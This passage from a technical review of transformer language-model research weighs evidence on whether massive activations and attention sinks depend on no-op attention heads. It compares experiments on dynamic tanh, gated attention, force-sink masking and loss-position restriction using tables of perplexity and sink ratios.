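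These results contradict the simple form of the sufficiency claim, because heads can use sinks to do nothing without creating outliers. The sink ratio measures attention, not output, and Sun, Canziani and colleagues do not report how much these heads add to the residual stream. But it would be surprising if the heads had all started to write something useful, since the sink ratio and perplexity barely changed. The full 2023 argument fits the results better than the simple form, because its third step already attributes the outliers' size to normalisation.

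The Olmo family of open language models provides weak support. Sun, Canziani and colleagues took their query-key normalisation from Olmo 3. Owen and colleagues had found no massive activations in an earlier member of the family, OLMo-2-7B, but did find them in the first-generation OLMo-7B, where setting them to zero raised perplexity from 7.14 to 15,550. The support is weak because the models differ in more than their normalisation.

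The last two rows of the table concern the feed-forward block, which produces the outlier in Llama and Qwen models. The block does this efficiently, but it isn't necessary. The model without feed-forward blocks still reached 637, because attention blocks can also build up large values gradually over several layers.

### The disagreement over dynamic tanh

In the 7-billion-parameter model, dynamic tanh lowered the largest activation to 153 and slightly improved perplexity, to 10.0. Sun, Canziani and colleagues conclude that models do not need outliers to perform well.

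Qiu and colleagues concluded that outliers are essential, partly because dynamic tanh raised the loss in their own runs by 0.25, which makes perplexity about 29% higher.

The learning rate is the most likely reason for the disagreement. Sun, Canziani and colleagues used a peak rate of 0.0003 for both models. Qiu and colleagues trained the ordinary model at 0.0043, but the plain dynamic-tanh model diverged at 0.001 and converged only at 0.0005, the lowest rate they tried. They therefore compared it with an ordinary model trained at about nine times that rate, and they do not report how the ordinary model performs at 0.0005.

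In the table of training settings, when Sun, Canziani and colleagues cut the learning rate of their ordinary model eightfold, from 0.0006 to 0.000075, perplexity rose from 10.0 to 11.8, an increase of about 0.17 in loss. If the Qwen model were equally sensitive, the lower rate would explain about two-thirds of the gap of 0.25. The two set-ups differ in so many ways that this is no more than a guess, but the missing comparison is a serious weakness in the argument that outliers are essential.

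Model size is a less likely explanation. The Qwen model has 2 billion parameters, between the 7-billion-parameter model and the 1-billion-parameter Llama model of Owen and colleagues, where dynamic tanh hardly lowered accuracy. The amount of training was also similar, at 100 to 120 billion tokens in all three studies.

However, Owen and colleagues' results are less favourable to dynamic tanh than this comparison suggests. When both models had variance rescaling, the one with dynamic tanh scored 2.2 points lower. Dynamic tanh may do little harm at modest settings but prevent a model from benefiting from more demanding ones.

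In the Qwen runs, the dynamic-tanh model trained stably at the full learning rate of 0.0043 after Qiu and colleagues added gated attention, although it did best at 0.002. The gap in loss then fell to 0.084. Training without normalisation is evidently easier when heads can do nothing through a gate. This is consistent with the no-op argument, and it suggests that outliers are one way to keep attention stable at high learning rates, but that not every model needs them.

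### Reserving dimensions for the first token

Peng and colleagues separated sinks from outliers in a different way. They began by asking how a model recognises the first token when any word can be there. Part of the answer is that averaging makes vectors shorter. Suppose all value vectors have length 1 and any two of them have an average dot product of $\alpha^2$. If a token attends to the others with weights $p_i$, the expected squared length of its attention output is

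$$\alpha^2 + (1-\alpha^2)\sum_i p_i^2$$

The first token can attend only to itself, so its squared attention weights sum to 1 and its attention output has the full length. For a token that attends evenly to $n$ tokens, the sum is $1/n$ and the output is shorter. In the first layer of Llama-3.1-8B, without a beginning-of-sequence token, the average output length was 0.87 for the first token, 0.66 for the ninth and 0.59 for the sixty-fifth. Later feed-forward blocks can amplify this difference.

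They then built a model that does not have to do this. "Force-sink masking" reserves 16 of the 2,048 dimensions for the first token. Before every normalisation step, the model zeroes the first token's other dimensions and every other token's reserved dimensions. The masking adds no parameters.

The mask produces the same kind of input to attention as an outlier does. If the 16 remaining entries are equal in size, RMSNorm scales each to $\sqrt{2048/16}$, or about 11.3 before the gain, whether they started at 0.1 or 1,000, and the other entries are exactly zero. In an ordinary model, an entry must be enormous for RMSNorm to shrink the others close to zero.

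The table shows the share of heads with a sink on the first token and the average accuracy on five tests. The models in the table that were trained on 20 billion tokens used a learning rate of 0.0003. To keep the comparison fair, Peng and colleagues widened the feed-forward blocks of the models without gates.

| Model, about 1.4 billion parameters | Sink ratio, 20B tokens | Accuracy, 20B tokens | Sink ratio, 100B tokens | Accuracy, 100B tokens |
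|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 54.1% | 52.3% | 85.6% | 61.6% |
| Gated attention | 0.5% | 54.6% | 2.4% | 61.6% |
| 16 reserved dimensions | 71.3% | 54.6% | 92.7% | 61.1% |
| 32 reserved dimensions | – | – | 92.4% | 61.9% |

The models with reserved dimensions had more sinks than the ordinary model, but their hidden states had much smaller lengths. Peng and colleagues show these lengths only in plots and do not report the largest activation. The outliers must also be smaller, however, because no entry of a vector can exceed the vector's length.

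This result is further evidence against sufficiency, and it supports the earlier calculation that an outlier matters mainly because it shrinks everything around it. It provides little evidence about necessity, because the mask does what an outlier would otherwise do. The experiment does not show how a model with ordinary normalisation and no mask could work without an outlier.

The modified models performed about as well as the ordinary model, but the claimed improvement is doubtful. Peng and colleagues say that their methods consistently outperform the ordinary model in the longer runs. Across the last three checkpoints, however, the models with reserved dimensions ranged from 0.5 points below the ordinary model to 0.3 above it. The benefit of gated attention also disappeared. Peng and colleagues also argue that earlier and stronger sinks improve a model, but the gated model had almost no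 sinks and was just as accurate.

### Outliers without sinks?

The most difficult result for the no-op argument comes from changing which positions count towards the training loss. Normally every position counts, but Sun, Canziani and colleagues restricted the loss to a range of them, so that some models trained only on predictions with at least about 1,000 or 2,000 tokens of context.

| Positions included in the loss | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
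|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 256 | 12.4 | 42.1% | 5,411 |
| 1 to 1,024 | 10.6 | 46.3% | 4,442 |
| 1 to 4,096 | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| 1,024 to 4,096 | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |
| 1,024 to 5,120 | 10.1 | 8.0% | 42,365 |
| 2,048 to 4,096 | 10.6 | 1.2% | 7,193 |
| 2,048 to 6,144 | 10.0 | 5.8% | 30,634 |

Without short contexts, the sink ratio fell from 46.0% to between 1.2% and 13.0%. The largest activation rose in every case, to as much as 11 times its usual size. That peak is also well above the 12,275 that the model reached without weight decay. If heads really stopped using sinks in these models, then no-op heads are not necessary for outliers, because the outliers grew even when they no longer helped heads perform no-ops.

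Sun, Canziani and colleagues conclude that sinks mainly help with short-range prediction. A head that works on nearby tokens can ignore distant ones by putting its spare attention on the first token. But a token with 2,000 others before it has more distant tokens to ignore than a token with 20, so on this explanation we should expect sinks in the long-context models too.

A simpler possibility is that the sink ratio misses the sinks in the long-context models. Sun, Canziani and colleagues calculate it on inputs of 64 tokens. Training never applied a loss to these models' predictions at those positions, so it affected the hidden states there only through what later tokens read from them. Heads that are idle at position 3,000 may therefore behave differently at position 30. The largest activation appears to come from inputs as long as the training context, so the two numbers may come from different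 texts.

The threshold of 0.3 could also miss idle heads. A head with an attention weight of 0.29 on the first token and on each of two full stops would have 0.87 of its attention on likely sinks and still not count.

On long inputs, heads can also keep their output small by spreading attention evenly across tokens. If value vectors have equal lengths and random directions, the average of $n$ of them is about $1/\sqrt{n}$ times the length of one. Spreading attention evenly would reduce the output to about an eighth over 64 tokens and a sixty-fourth over 4,096. Real value vectors have directions in common, so the effect would be weaker. This could explain how heads do nothing without a sink, but the huge outliers would then be harder to explain, because such heads do not need them.

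A small change to the input can greatly change the sink ratio. When Peng and colleagues removed the marker that normally opens Mistral-7B's texts, the ratio fell from 87.5% to 1.9%, while the loss improved slightly, from 2.44 to 2.39. The heads presumably still had nothing useful to add in many cases, and the model worked without a visible sink on the first token. Heads may therefore be idle even when the ratio is near zero.

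The size of the outliers may have a separate cause. The early tokens in the long-context models do not have to predict anything, so a huge value in their hidden states does not directly increase the loss. Peng and colleagues tested a much milder version of this change by removing the loss only at the opening marker, which they expected to make sinks form more easily. After 20 billion tokens of training, the sink ratio was lower than in the ordinary model at two learning rates and higher at a third, so removing the loss at a position does not reliably make it a stronger sink.

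The long-context models are a possible but not yet convincing counterexample to the claim that outliers require no-op heads. To settle the question, researchers would need to measure attention from the positions that counted towards the loss, and the size of each head's output there. If the heads were active and had no sinks, some other process must have created activations above 40,000. If many heads were idle, with their attention on tokens that carry outliers, the result would fit the no-op argument.
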